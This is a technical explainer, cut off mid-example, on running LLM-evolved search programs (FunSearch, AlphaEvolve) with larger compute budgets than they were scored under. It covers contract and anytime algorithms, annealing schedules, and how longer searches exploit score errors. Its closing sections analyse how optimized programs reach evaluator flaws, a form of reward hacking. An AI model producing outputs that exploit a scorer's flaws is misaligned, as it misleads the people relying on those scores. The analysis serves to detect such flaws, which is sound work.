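# Running evolved search programs with more compute than they were tested with

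## Evolved programs that search, and the budget they are scored under

An evolved program is the result of repeated rewriting and selection. Genetic programming, the older approach, typically makes random edits to code. In newer systems, a large language model (LLM) proposes the edits, and a fixed piece of code called the evaluator runs and scores each new version. Further edits start from the higher-scoring versions.

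Many evolved programs are themselves search procedures. Each run tries many candidate solutions and returns the best one found, so the quality of the result depends on how much computation the run gets. The evaluator limits each run, often to seconds or minutes of computation. Someone who later uses the program may have a day or a cluster of machines available, and has to decide whether to spend them on running it.

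### The evolutionary loop

Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues (2023), in *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models*, introduced FunSearch, a Google DeepMind system. The user supplies a function that scores candidate solutions and an initial program, which can be trivial. FunSearch then repeatedly samples two programs from a database, favoring those with high scores, places them in a prompt in order of score, and has the LLM write the next version. An evaluator runs each new program on a set of inputs. If the program exceeds its time or memory limit, or returns something invalid, the system discards it. Otherwise it combines the scores, for instance as a mean, and stores the program. To preserve variety, FunSearch keeps several separate populations, called islands. Every four hours it wipes the half whose best programs score lowest and restarts each from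 a top program of a surviving island.

FunSearch evolves one short function, while its successor, AlphaEvolve, evolves entire files. In *AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025), the LLM returns its changes as search-and-replace blocks, and comment markers in the source file show which code it may change. The evaluator is outside these markers. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of how people work with AlphaEvolve, describes the evaluation function as code that runs on every candidate and cannot be modified by the system, although evolved programs sometimes exploit loopholes in it.

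The method has since spread. *AgenticEvolve* (2026) lists OpenEvolve, ShinkaEvolve and LLaMEA among the systems that mutate programs with an LLM. InfoQ's *Google's AlphaEvolve Reaches General Availability with Evolutionary Code Optimization as a Service* (2026) reports that any Google Cloud customer can now run AlphaEvolve on their own code.

### The outer budget and the inner budget

An experiment that evolves search programs has an outer budget, which sets how many programs the loop produces, and an inner budget, which sets what each program may use when it runs. *RadonBench* (2026), a benchmark of search methods for problems in combinatorial geometry, includes AlphaEvolve-style experiments in which the outer loop made 20 mutations. Each resulting program then ran its own search with up to 1,000 calls to a problem-specific function, and the evaluator scored at most 32 of the candidates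 the program returned.

If someone raises the 20 to 200, the loop ends with a different program, perhaps a better one, but the evaluator has still tested that program with 1,000 calls. If someone instead raises a finished program's 1,000 calls to 10,000, the same code runs under conditions that no evaluation covered. The effects of this larger inner budget are hard to foresee. A program's evaluation budget is the time, memory, iterations and hardware it had when the evaluator scored it, and its deployment budget is what it has of these resources in use.

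Terminology varies between papers. *Evolving Ranking Functions for Canonical Blow-Ups in Positive Characteristic* (2026), for example, uses "inner loop" for the LLM's generation of code mutations, which is part of the outer budget as defined above.

### Search mode

*Mathematical Exploration and Discovery at Scale* (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues, 2025), which applied AlphaEvolve to 67 mathematical problems, gives the clearest account of evolved programs that search. As an illustration, it uses the task of finding a graph on 50 vertices with as many edges as possible and no triangles or four-cycles. A conventional local search starts with a random graph, adds or removes one edge at a time, and keeps the changes that raise the score. FunSearch instead looked for a short program that generates a good graph. But an LLM call usually takes vastly more compute than adding an edge. When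 scoring also takes little compute, the conventional search can try so many more graphs that it is hard to beat.

In search mode, every program in the population is a search heuristic, a procedure that looks for good solutions without a guarantee of finding the best. The evaluator runs each heuristic for a fixed time, 100 seconds in the paper's example, and scores it by the best object it finds. One slow LLM call can therefore start a fast search through millions of candidates. Novikov and colleagues had already described the same arrangement, with 1,000 seconds as their example.

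In both accounts, a new heuristic receives the best construction found so far, and the evaluator measures whether it can improve on that construction. Early in an experiment, this favours programs that make large gains from random or simple starts, while later it favours programs that fine-tune constructions already close to the best known. The final construction often comes from a sequence of specialized heuristics, each continuing from where another stopped.

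Chaining makes it harder to state what budget produced a result. If ten heuristics take turns improving a construction for 100 seconds each, the final construction took 1,000 seconds of successful search, but no single program ran for more than 100. The last program also doesn't contain the other nine. It got its score from a near-optimal start, so the score is no evidence of what it would do from a random one, however long it ran. The test record for a chained heuristic should therefore include the starting construction as well as the time limit.

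Georgiev and colleagues used search mode where they wanted the constructions and did not need the programs to be interpretable or general. People can study and check a construction after the search has ended. How the heuristic performs with a larger budget becomes important when someone also keeps it to run for longer or on new problems. Google expects customers to want such programs, since Google Cloud's *Overview of AlphaEvolve* lists "optimize the optimizer" problems among the suitable uses.

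Novikov and colleagues started with a standard gradient-based optimizer and had AlphaEvolve rewrite it to find faster ways of multiplying matrices. The evaluator ran each version on a set of matrix sizes from several random starting points, and recorded the lowest number of multiplications reached and the share of starts that reached it. One evolved optimizer found a procedure that multiplies two 4 × 4 complex matrices with 48 scalar multiplications, while Strassen's 1969 method, applied recursively, needs 49.

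### Evolved programs that contain no search

Other evolved programs, such as FunSearch's heuristic for online bin packing, do a fixed amount of work and stop. Items arrive one at a time, and each must go into a bin before the next appears. For each item, the evolved function assigns a priority to every bin, and a fixed skeleton of code puts the item into the bin with the highest priority. The program finishes when the last item is placed, so extra time would not change the result.

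Such a program can still run under conditions outside its test, but these come from its input. Romera-Paredes and colleagues evolved the heuristic on instances with as many items as those in the smallest of four public datasets. It used 5.30% more bins than a theoretical lower bound on that dataset and 2.47% more on the largest. Best fit, a common rule that puts each item in the fullest bin with room for it, used 5.81% and 4.94% more. These results are good evidence about how the heuristic performs on larger problems, but they provide no evidence about longer runs. Georgiev and colleagues also test transfer to new inputs in AlphaEvolve's "generalizer mode", where they score one program over a range of problem sizes.

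A program can gain or lose a search as it evolves. In a tutorial for AlphaEvolve, Google starts with a program that plans a tour of 50 cities by always going to the nearest unvisited city, which involves no search among complete tours. Google tells users to expect improvements in the style of 2-opt, a method that repeatedly removes two links of a tour, reconnects the pieces the other way round and keeps the new tour if it is shorter. Such code can use extra time if it is given any. Whether an evolved program searches therefore depends on its final version, not its starting version or its description.

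Novikov and colleagues suspect that programs that build a solution directly are the better choice for problems with highly symmetric solutions, and customized searches for problems whose solutions lack symmetry.

### The limits that evaluators set

Novikov and colleagues report that FunSearch evaluates each program for at most 20 minutes on one CPU, while AlphaEvolve can evaluate a program for hours, in parallel and on specialized chips. They consider it feasible to use on the order of 100 compute-hours to evaluate one candidate.

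In Google's commercial version of AlphaEvolve, the customer sets the time limit. Google Cloud's *Quantify the optimization target* explains that the customer hosts and runs the evaluator, while AlphaEvolve only proposes programs and receives scores. Google Cloud's *AlphaEvolve API reference* recommends a cutoff of 30 minutes or less, after which the evaluator should terminate the program and submit a severe penalty as its score. Among open frameworks, AlphaApollo's *Evolving Config* sets a default limit of 300 seconds for each execution of Python code, and an example in LLM4AD's *Evaluate Module* sets the evaluator's timeout to 10 seconds.

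| Setting | Outer budget | Limit on one run | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| FunSearch | about a million LLM samples | 20 minutes on one CPU | Romera-Paredes and colleagues; Novikov and colleagues |
| AlphaEvolve, search mode | thousands of LLM samples can suffice | 1,000 seconds (example) | Novikov and colleagues |
| AlphaEvolve, search mode | varies by problem | 100 seconds (example) | Georgiev and colleagues |
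| AlphaEvolve-style experiment | 20 mutations | 1,000 function calls | *RadonBench* |
| AlphaEvolve cloud service | 100 programs or 24 hours (defaults) | 30 minutes (recommended) | Google Cloud |
| AlphaApollo | 10 rounds per problem (default) | 300 seconds (default) | AlphaApollo |

Iteration counts in papers and manuals usually refer to the outer loop. OpenEvolve's quick start runs 50 iterations, and *CreativeBench* (2026) ran the same software for up to 10,000. Neither number measures how long any one program could search.

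A time limit can also be either a search budget or a timeout. A heuristic in search mode has a budget of 100 seconds, and a sensible one uses all of it. A timeout exists to stop runs that hang. *Evolving LLM fine-tuning hyperparameters with AlphaEvolve on Google Cloud* set its timeout at 40 minutes so that a full training run would finish first. If a program finishes in two seconds under a 30-minute timeout, its score reflects two seconds of work, and it has not been tested beyond that. It therefore helps to log how much each run used as well as its limit. In *RadonBench*, every program used all 1,000 of its allowed calls, but that count left out the programs' convexity checks.

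Evaluation budgets are short mainly to limit total compute, since the outer loop spends the inner budget once per program. Georgiev and colleagues note that with a fixed time per evaluation, total CPU hours grow in proportion to the number of LLM calls. Under the defaults of Google's service, with one candidate at a time and 30 minutes for each, 24 hours are enough for 48 candidates, fewer than half of the 100 that the default program limit allows. Novikov and colleagues point out that long evaluations also delay the next generation. The limit therefore does not show how long a program can usefully run. Someone who deploys a single program runs only one search and can let it run much longer.

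### What one budget measures

An interruptible, or anytime, algorithm can stop at any moment and return the best solution it has found so far. A contract algorithm instead needs its running time set in advance, and may return little of use if it stops earlier. A program's performance profile gives the expected quality of its result for each budget.

For a program *p* and a budget *b*, let *x* be the result of one run. It varies with the input and with the random numbers that the program draws. Let *V*(*x*) be the true value of the result, meaning how good it is for its real purpose, and *S*(*x*) the score that the evaluator computes for it. The performance profile in terms of true value is then

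*Q*(*p*, *b*) = E[*V*(*x*)],

where E is the average over inputs and random draws. The budget *b* has several components, so ten hours on one machine and one hour on ten machines are different values of *b*, even though the machine-hours are equal.

An evaluator with a fixed budget *b*₀ makes some number *n* of runs and, in the simplest case, reports their mean score:

Ŝ(*p*, *b*₀) = [*S*(*x*₁) + … + *S*(*x*ₙ)] / *n*.

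This estimates the average of *S* rather than of *V*, and only at one budget. When the score is exact, as when the evaluator counts the edges of a graph after verifying that it has no triangles or four-cycles, *S* and *V* are the same and the test differs from the use only in budget. When the score is a proxy, the estimate can be wrong even at *b*₀. The estimate is also noisy when *n* is small. *RadonBench* ran every program with the same random seed, so each score depends on one sequence of random numbers. The matrix-multiplication evaluator uses several starts, which give some idea of the spread.

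A program's score at one time limit is not enough to predict its score with more time. Suppose a program scores 0.90 after 100 seconds. It may have run out of new candidates after 80 seconds, in which case it will still score 0.90 after an hour. It may be halfway through a productive search and reach 0.97. Or it may be a contract algorithm, which is given its time limit in advance, and behave quite differently when that limit is an hour.

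If a program always keeps the object with the highest score, and a longer run continues the shorter one with the same random numbers, its score *S* cannot fall as the budget *b* grows. This conclusion follows from the program's code rather than its score. The object's true value can still fall. Suppose the best object after 100 seconds has a score and a true value of 10, and after 300 seconds the program finds another with a score of 11 and a true value of 6. The program returns the new object, even though its true value is lower.

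The same limits apply to comparisons. *CodeEvolve* (2025) warns that differences in evaluation budgets may affect its comparison with AlphaEvolve, for which it had to rely on reported numbers. Even with equal budgets, a program that leads at 100 seconds may trail at 1,000 if its curve flattens sooner. Anyone with a program scored at *b*₀ therefore has to ask what they can conclude about *Q*(*p*, *b*) at a larger *b* from the score, the code and the program's selection history, and what they should do before raising *b*.

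## Finding out how a program uses its time, memory and iterations

An evolved program's code usually shows whether a longer run continues a shorter one or differs from the start. Reading the code uses none of the larger budget. Evolved code can contain unexplained constants and remnants of earlier versions, so looking for specific items is easier than following the whole program.

### Reading the code

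You can start where the limit enters the program, which may be a function argument, a configuration file or a number in the code. From there, you can trace the value and mark each line that uses it or a variable computed from it. The next step is to find the items below and record each one's value, its unit (seconds, iterations or bytes) and whether it changes when the limit does.

| Item | Example that stays the same | Example that depends on the budget |
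|---|---|---|
| Clock reading | records elapsed time in a log | sets the size of each change from the time left |
| Loop bound | 1,000,000 iterations | until 95% of the limit has passed |
| Stopping rule | no neighbouring solution is better | no improvement for a tenth of the limit |
| Restart rule | after 10,000 failed changes | five runs of equal length within the limit |
| Cooling schedule | ends after 100 seconds | ends when the limit does |
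| Table or population size | 500 solutions | as many solutions as fit in memory |
| Call to an outside solver | 5 seconds per call | a tenth of the limit per call |

A setting that depends on the budget can change the search itself. Suppose a program spends nearly all its time in an outside solver. If each call gets 5 seconds, the program can make about 20 calls in 100 seconds and 200 in 1,000 seconds. If each call instead gets a tenth of the time limit, the program makes ten calls under either limit, but each lasts 100 seconds under the longer limit instead of 10. The solver may then return much better solutions than the rest of the program had to handle during evaluation.

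Some durations are hard to see because the code doesn't state them in seconds. If a loop multiplies a temperature by 0.9999 at every iteration, the temperature falls to a thousandth of its starting value after about 69,000 iterations. This takes about 69 seconds at 1,000 iterations per second, and half as long on a machine twice as fast. A time limit inside the evolved code also needs a separate note, because the LLM can raise it when editing the code.

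A short experiment can check this reading of the program. It runs the program twice with the same input and random seed, once with a limit of 100 seconds and once with 1,000, and logs the candidates that each run examines in its first 100 seconds. Both runs can stop there, so the experiment takes 200 seconds in total. If the logs match, the longer run continues the shorter one. If they differ from the start, something in the search depends on the limit. If they differ only after 90 seconds, the likely cause is a final phase that starts when 90% of the limit has passed.

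Programs that use the clock inside the search produce slightly different logs even at the same limit, because timing varies between runs. Replacing the clock with a counter that advances by a fixed amount each time the program reads it removes this variation.

### Four responses to a larger budget

Some programs stop by themselves. A 2-opt search ends when no exchange of links shortens the tour, and a loop set to run a million iterations ends after the last one. Raising the time limit doesn't change the results of these programs. To use the extra time, someone has to run the program again from other starting points or change its code.

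Other programs run until the limit but gain nothing from the later part. A hill climber accepts only changes that raise the score. If it has no restart rule, then once it reaches a solution with no better neighbour, it proposes and rejects the same neighbours until time runs out. A log of when the best score last improved will show this, but processor load won't, because the processor stays fully busy throughout.

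An interruptible program can use extra time by continuing the same search. A hill climber that restarts from random solutions and keeps the best one is a simple example. Some path-finding methods also do this. They find an acceptable route quickly, improve it, and stop once they have proved that no shorter route exists. The best solution so far must also be accessible from outside the program. If an evolved function returns its result only at the end, killing it early loses the best solution it had in memory. Writing each new best solution to a file prevents this.

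Contract algorithms use the time limit to set their internal parameters. Bernstein, Perkins and colleagues (2002), in *Scheduling Contract Algorithms on Multiple Processors*, point out that such an algorithm may have trouble using spare time if it finishes early or the deadline is extended. They add that contract algorithms are often more intuitive to design and typically need simpler data structures. An evaluator that gives every run the same time limit doesn't show how these algorithms depend on it. Code scored with a limit of 100 seconds is in effect a different, untested program when a user runs it with a limit of 1,000 seconds.

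The contract can specify something other than running time. *Optimal Scheduling of Contract Algorithms for Anytime Problem-Solving* names polynomial-time approximation schemes as a rich source of contract algorithms. The user of such a scheme chooses how far the answer may be from the optimum, and a smaller error takes longer to reach. In an evolved program, a search depth or grid resolution can control the running time in the same way.

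Many programs combine contract and interruptible behaviour. One may follow a contract for the first 80% of its time limit, then climb from the best solution until time runs out. Another may be interruptible in time but set its table size from the available memory, so more memory changes the run from the start. The classification therefore has to cover each phase and each resource separately.

### An annealing example

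Simulated annealing is a local search that sometimes accepts a worse solution, which lets it leave a solution whose neighbours are all worse. If a change lowers the score by *d*, the program accepts it with probability exp(−*d*/*T*), where *T* is the temperature. At high temperatures it accepts almost anything. As the temperature falls, it turns into a hill climber. In this short version, one line decides how the program responds to a larger budget:

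```python
def search(x, limit):
    start, best = clock(), x
    D = 100                       # alternative: D = limit
    while clock() - start < limit:
        t = clock() - start
        T = 10 * 0.001 ** (t / D)
        y = random_neighbour(x)
        d = score(x) - score(y)
        if d <= 0 or random() < exp(-d / T):
            x = y
        if score(x) > score(best):
            best = x
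    return best
```

The temperature is 10 × (0.001)^(*t*/*D*), so it starts at 10 and reaches 0.01 when *t* = *D*. With a limit of 100 seconds, the two versions of the line give the same run, and an evaluator with that limit cannot tell them apart. With a limit of 1,000 seconds they differ:

| Elapsed time | *T* with *D* = 100 s | Chance of accepting a loss of 1 | *T* with *D* = 1,000 s | Chance of accepting a loss of 1 |
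|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 10 | 90% | 10 | 90% |
| 50 s | 0.32 | 4% | 7.1 | 87% |
| 100 s | 0.01 | practically 0 | 5.0 | 82% |
| 500 s | 10⁻¹⁴ | practically 0 | 0.32 | 4% |
| 1,000 s | 10⁻²⁹ | practically 0 | 0.01 | practically 0 |

With *D* fixed at 100 seconds, the search is effectively frozen for its last 900 seconds. It can still accept improvements, but once it reaches a solution without better neighbours, it has almost no chance of leaving. None of the extra time is spent at the temperatures where annealing is most useful. For example, the temperature falls from 1 to 0.1 in a third of *D*, or 33 seconds, however long the program runs afterwards.

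The time at which the program freezes depends on the scale of the score. If typical losses are 0.001 instead of 1, the program still accepts 90% of them at a temperature of 0.01, and it freezes some time between 100 and 200 seconds. A reader of the code therefore has to compare the temperature with the score differences that actually occur.

When *D* is taken from the limit, the temperature takes 333 seconds to fall from 1 to 0.1. Slower cooling usually gives annealing a better chance of a good final solution. But after 100 seconds the temperature is about 5.0 instead of 0.01, so the two runs have followed different paths from the start. If someone stops the longer run at that point, its current solution is still close to random, and its best solution so far is probably worse than the result of a complete 100-second run.

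The 1,000-second run is likely to score higher than the shorter run. But because it does not continue the shorter run, it can score lower on a particular input and seed, even if the program keeps the best solution it has found so far.

Classifying a program takes more than the name of the method it uses. Bernstein and colleagues list simulated annealing and hill climbing as interruptible algorithms. That fits the version of simulated annealing with *D* = 100, which behaves the same way whatever the limit. The version with *D* = limit meets their definition of a contract algorithm, because it sets an internal parameter from the time it has.

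A user can also spend 1,000 seconds without changing the cooling by running the 100-second search ten times with different random seeds and keeping the best result. If a single run has a 20% chance of reaching some target score, ten independent runs have an 89% chance (1 − 0.8¹⁰) of reaching it at least once. Each run stays within the limit that the evaluator used. With *D* = 100, a single long run would fail after about three hours, when the temperature rounds to zero and the program divides by it, so a 100-second test cannot reveal the fault.

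### Measuring performance profiles

The idea of an algorithm that trades time for quality comes from robot planning. In *An Analysis of Time-Dependent Planning*, Dean and Boddy (1988) considered a robot that must classify objects on a conveyor belt before they reach its end. More analysis makes a correct classification more likely, but the time available varies from object to object. They coined the term "anytime algorithms" for procedures that a user can suspend and resume with negligible overhead, that return an answer whenever they are stopped, and whose answers improve in a well-behaved way as they run longer.

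A reader can establish the first two properties of an evolved program from its code. The third concerns its performance profile, which can take several shapes according to Dean and Boddy. In "one-shot improvement", the result is worth nothing until some moment and has its full value afterwards, as with a program that must finish before its result is usable. In another, quality rises linearly and then stays level. With "diminishing returns", quality keeps rising, but at a rate that never increases.

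These shapes matter when several programs must share the same extra hour. Dean and Boddy show that, when returns diminish, a scheduler should give each small slice of time to the task whose result is improving fastest at that moment. This rule is risky for a search that makes no progress for twenty minutes and then finds a much better region, because its returns do not diminish and the scheduler would stop running it during the flat stretch. A flat stretch in a log is good evidence that a program has finished only when something in the code explains it, such as a frozen temperature.

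Boddy and Dean (1989), in *Solving Time-Dependent Planning Problems*, measured profiles for a simulated robot courier that plans the order of its deliveries and the path to each address. They saw no way to find out exactly how their planning algorithms behaved without running them, so they collected statistics over randomly generated grids of a fixed size, where each cell was blocked with probability 0.2. The robot needed about three times the direct travel time between two points without a planned path, and 1.07 times with a complete one. The expected saving grew linearly with planning time until the path was complete, after which further planning saved nothing.

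Boddy and Dean's second algorithm improved delivery tours by exchanging pairs of links. When it ran to completion on these grids, it came within 2% of the optimal length on average. For tours of 100 cities, they cite an average of about 8% above optimal for methods of this kind. A profile therefore describes a program on a particular set of inputs, and one measured on small problems can overestimate how well the program will do on larger ones. Boddy and Dean also note that an algorithm can have several profiles, one for each property of its result. For an evolved program, the score and the true value are two such properties, and their profiles can diverge.

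How long it takes to measure a profile depends on the type of program. For an interruptible program, one run of 800 seconds gives the quality at 100, 200, 400 and 800 seconds, if the program logs its best solution along the way. A contract program needs a separate run for each point, because its quality at 200 seconds means the quality it reaches when its limit is set to 200 seconds. The same four points take 1,500 seconds per input and seed. Plotting the log of a single 800-second contract run would give a curve that is too low at the early points.

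A program that calls an outside solver combines two searches with separate performance profiles. *Using Anytime Algorithms in Intelligent Systems* (Zilberstein, 1996) surveys the control problems that arise when a system contains several anytime algorithms. Evolved programs often divide the running time between the two searches with a hard-coded rule, such as allowing each solver call a tenth of the time limit. That rule may have worked well at 100 seconds, but the evaluator's score is no evidence that it will work well at 1,000.

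### Running a contract algorithm when the stopping time is unknown

A user who does not know when a search will have to stop can still use a contract algorithm by running it repeatedly with increasing limits. In *Composing Real-Time Systems* (1991), Russell and Zilberstein suggested doubling the limit each time (1, 2, 4, 8 and so on), according to Bernstein and colleagues. When the search has to stop, the user takes the best solution from the runs that have finished.

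The cost of this arrangement is its acceleration ratio: the elapsed time divided by the length of the longest finished contract, at the worst possible moment of interruption. The worst moment is just before a contract ends, when its time is spent but its solution is not yet available. Suppose the contract of length 2ᵏ is about to end. The elapsed time is then

1 + 2 + 4 + … + 2ᵏ = 2ᵏ⁺¹ − 1,

and the longest finished contract has length 2ᵏ⁻¹. The ratio is

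(2ᵏ⁺¹ − 1) / 2ᵏ⁻¹ = 4 − 1/2ᵏ⁻¹,

which approaches 4 as *k* grows. Of the elapsed time, about half went into the unfinished contract, a quarter into the one that supplies the result, and a quarter into all the earlier ones. Just after a contract ends, the ratio is only about 2.

If the first contract lasts 100 seconds and each later one is twice as long as the one before, the contracts end after 100, 300, 700 and 1,500 seconds. When the program is interrupted at 1,000 seconds, its longest finished contract is 400 seconds, so the total running time is 2.5 times the length of that contract. At 1,499 seconds the longest finished contract is still 400 seconds, and the ratio is about 3.75.

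*Contract Scheduling With Predictions* (Angelopoulos and Kamali, 2020) gives the ratio as *a*²/(*a* − 1) when each contract is *a* times as long as the previous one. The ratio is lowest at *a* = 2, where it is 4, and rises to 4.5 at *a* = 1.5 and *a* = 3. With slower growth, too much time goes to short contracts, and with faster growth, a very long contract may be lost.

No irregular sequence of lengths can beat this on one processor either. Bernstein and colleagues credit the proof to Zilberstein, Charpillet and Chassaing (1999), in *Real-Time Problem-Solving with Contract Algorithms*, and their own proof for several processors becomes short when there is only one. Let *x*ₖ be the length of contract *k*, *H*ₖ the total length of the first *k* contracts, and *R* the acceleration ratio. Just before contract *k* + 2 ends, the elapsed time is *H*ₖ₊₂ and the longest finished contract is *x*ₖ₊₁,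 so

*H*ₖ₊₂ ≤ *R* *x*ₖ₊₁ = *R* (*H*ₖ₊₁ − *H*ₖ).

Write *P*ₖ for the growth *H*ₖ₊₁/*H*ₖ and divide by *H*ₖ₊₁. This gives

*P*ₖ₊₁ ≤ *R* (1 − 1/*P*ₖ).

If the growth does not decrease at some point, so that *P*ₖ₊₁ ≥ *P*ₖ for some *k*, then *R* ≥ *P*ₖ²/(*P*ₖ − 1). If it always decreases, it approaches a limit, and the same inequality holds with that limit in place of *P*ₖ. For every *a* above 1, *a*²/(*a* − 1) is at least 4, because *a*² − 4*a* + 4 = (*a* − 2)² cannot be negative. So *R* is at least 4 in both cases.

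*Decision-Theoretic Approaches for Improved Learning-Augmented Algorithms* (2025) states that, under very mild assumptions, doubling schedules are also the only ones that reach a ratio of 4. Adding processors lowers the best possible ratio. Bernstein and colleagues prove that on *m* processors it is (*m* + 1)^((*m* + 1)/*m*)/*m*, which is about 2.6 for two processors, 1.9 for four and 1.4 for ten.

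Users of evolved programs often know their deployment budget. If the deadline is certain, a single contract of that length loses nothing. If the deadline is only likely, Angelopoulos and Kamali scale the doubling schedule so that a contract ends exactly at the expected time. For an expected stop at 1,000 seconds, the last contracts last 125, 250 and 500 seconds. The ratio at 1,000 seconds is then 2, and the worst case at other times is still 4. But an interruption at 999 seconds loses the 500-second contract and raises the ratio to almost 4. Planning for the last contract to end at 900 seconds protects against stops up to 10% early, but raises the ratio at the expected time to about 2.2.

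All these results assume that a longer contract never gives a worse solution. Bernstein and colleagues make this an explicit condition on the performance profile. For an evolved program scored at 100 seconds, the assumption is untested for any longer contract. The doubling schedule makes the program interruptible, but its 200-second and 400-second contracts are still longer than the one evaluated. Running ten contracts of 100 seconds each would avoid this problem. That schedule has a worse acceleration ratio because its longest finished contract stays at 100 seconds, but the ratio doesn't account for the benefit of taking the best of ten attempts.

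### Larger tables, beams and populations

Extra memory can change a search even when its time limit stays the same. Many programs keep a table of candidates they have already examined, to avoid scoring them twice. Suppose a program examines 10,000 new candidates per second and its table holds a million, so the table fills after 100 seconds. If the evaluation budget is also 100 seconds, the evaluator has never scored the program with a full table. In a 1,000-second run, the program has to discard old entries or stop adding new ones, and it starts to repeat work. A table ten times as large would prevent this, although each lookup may take longer because a smaller share of the table fits in the processor's fast cache.

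In tabu search, a table also steers the search by listing recent solutions that the program may not return to. A longer list pushes the search further from where it has been. This helps it leave a poor region, but can also block the way to a good solution nearby.

Beam search builds solutions step by step and keeps only the best *w* partial solutions after each step. A larger *w* needs more memory and more time per step. It usually finds better solutions, but it can return a worse one even when the final score is exact. Suppose the first step produces A with a score of 5 and B with a score of 4. A leads to one partial solution with a score of 7, while B leads to two, with scores of 9 and 8. With *w* = 1, the program keeps A, then its only continuation, and reaches a final score of 12. With *w* = 2, it keeps both A and B after the first step, but B's two continuations take both places after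 the second. If the best final score they lead to is 10, the program returns a worse solution than it did with *w* = 1.

Population methods keep a set of solutions and combine or alter them in each generation. With 100,000 evaluations, a population of 100 gets 1,000 generations, while a population of 1,000 gets 100. The larger population keeps more variety, but if the time limit stays the same, the run may end before the solutions have improved much. If the time limit is raised and the population stays at 100, the solutions can become near copies of each other, and later generations then add little. Multiplying both the population and the time limit by ten keeps the number of generations at 1,000 and takes ten times the computation.

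In other programs, memory use grows with time. A best-first search stores every state it has yet to explore. If it adds 50,000 states per second at 200 bytes each, it needs 1 gigabyte after 100 seconds and 10 gigabytes after 1,000. On an 8-gigabyte machine, memory runs out after 800 seconds at the latest, even if the time limit is longer. The notes on the code should therefore include each data structure's growth rate as well as its initial size.

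### What reading the code cannot settle

The code shows that an interruptible search can keep improving, but seldom by how much. That depends on the problem, in particular on how common better solutions are and how hard they are to reach from the current one. A hill climber with random restarts may find its best solution in the first second or on the last day. The code also doesn't show whether a solution with a higher score has a higher true value, or whether evolution favoured programs that do well early.

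Running times can also be hard to predict from a program's code. Bernstein and colleagues give the example of a search with a depth limit. Its worst-case time can be calculated from the depth and the number of choices at each step, but the actual time can be much shorter. The time per iteration may also change during a run. If each new solution is compared with all earlier ones, ten times as many solutions take about a hundred times as many comparisons, so a run ten times as long produces only about three times as many solutions.

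When an outside solver's source code is not available, calls to it leave the largest gap in what is known about the program's resource use. The solver may switch methods after a certain time, start additional threads or adjust its memory use to the machine. Its manual may describe some of this, but a log of the time, memory and result of each call is firmer evidence of what the solver does under the settings in use. If the evolved program bases the solver's limit on its own limit, the log has to come from a run with the larger limit.

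## Checking whether longer search exploits errors in the score

When a longer run continues a shorter one and the program keeps its highest-scoring solution, the score cannot fall, but the true value can. Whether it does depends on the errors in the score. Write the score of a solution *x* as its true value plus an error:

*S*(*x*) = *V*(*x*) + *e*(*x*).

Let *a* be the solution after a short run and *b* the one after a longer run. Then

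*V*(*b*) − *V*(*a*) = [*S*(*b*) − *S*(*a*)] − [*e*(*b*) − *e*(*a*)].

The first bracket is never negative, because the program replaces *a* only when it finds a higher score. The true value therefore falls exactly when the error grows by more than the score does.

### Choosing the best of *n* candidates

A search that returns the highest-scoring of many candidates favours good solutions, but also solutions whose scores have large positive errors. To compare the two effects, suppose a program draws *n* candidates independently, and that their true values and score errors are independent of each other and normally distributed, each with mean 0 and variance 1.

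The score is then normal with variance 2, so its standard deviation is √2. If *m*ₙ is the expected maximum of *n* standard normal draws, the winning candidate has an expected score of √2 *m*ₙ. Value and error have the same distribution, so neither contributes more than the other on average, and each makes up half of the winner's score. The expected true value of the winner is therefore

√2 *m*ₙ / 2 = *m*ₙ / √2.

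| Candidates examined | Expected score of the winner | Expected true value | Expected error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 1.77 |
| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 | 2.29 |
| 10,000 | 5.45 | 2.72 | 2.72 |
| 100,000 | 6.20 | 3.10 | 3.10 |
| 1,000,000 | 6.88 | 3.44 | 3.44 |

Longer search helps here, since the true value rises in every row. But the score exceeds the true value by more in each row, and only half of each improvement in the score is real. In general, if true values have variance *v* and errors have variance *w*, the fraction of an improvement that is real is *v*/(*v* + *w*). When the standard deviation of the errors is three times that of the true values, *w* is nine times *v* and only 10% of the improvement is real.

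If the errors are random noise, repeated scoring reduces them. The mean of four scores has a quarter of the error variance, which raises the real share in the example from 50% to 80%. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) describes using AlphaEvolve to design probes, small classifiers that take a language model's internal activations as input. The evolved programs gained less on test metrics than expected from their scores during evolution. Noise in the evaluation was one of the difficulties, and the researchers reduced it by running several random seeds inside the evaluation function. Averaging does not help with a fixed flaw that gives the same wrong score every time.

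### A rare flaw that beats every sound solution

Errors in evaluation code are often nothing like normal noise. The score may be exact for almost every candidate and wildly wrong for a few. Suppose one candidate in 100,000 exploits a flaw that gives it a higher score than any sound solution. If a program draws *n* candidates independently, the chance that it meets at least one flawed candidate is

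1 − (1 − 1/100,000)ⁿ,

and once it has met one, it returns a flawed solution however long it continues. To see the effect on the result, let sound candidates have exact scores with a standard normal distribution, and let a flawed candidate have a true value of 0, no better than an average candidate.

| Candidates examined | Chance of meeting the flaw | Average true value of the result |
|---|---|---|
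| 1,000 | 1% | 3.21 |
| 10,000 | 10% | 3.49 |
| 100,000 | 63% | 1.61 |
| 1,000,000 | 99.995% | 0.00 |

The average true value peaks at about 7,000 candidates and then falls sharply. Midway through the fall, few individual results are close to the average. After 100,000 candidates, the result is either very good, with a true value of about 4.4, or worthless.

A program that examines ten candidates per second gets through 1,000 in a 100-second evaluation and about a million in a 28-hour run. The evaluator would probably never see the flaw that determines the long run's result. Even 20 evaluation runs with different seeds examine only 20,000 candidates in total and have an 82% chance of missing it. Comparing the scores wouldn't reveal the flaw either, because the long run returns the highest score.

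### Searches that climb towards a flaw

These calculations assume that each candidate is an independent draw, but most embedded searches build new candidates from earlier ones with high scores. If the score jumps only at the flawed candidate, such a search doesn't tend to move towards it, and may spend a long run in a region that contains no flaw. If the score rises gradually on the way to the flaw, the higher scores lead the search to it.

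Suppose the score rises towards the flaw from 2% of starting points, and a hill climber examines 200 candidates per climb before restarting. On average, it reaches the flaw on its 50th climb, after examining 10,000 candidates, compared with 100,000 if the candidates were drawn independently.

A constraint checked only at separate points can produce such a slope. Imagine a search for a function on the interval from 0 to 1 that is nowhere negative and has the smallest possible average. The evaluator checks the sign only at 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1. One family of candidates is

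*f*(*x*) = 1 − *a* sin²(10π*x*).

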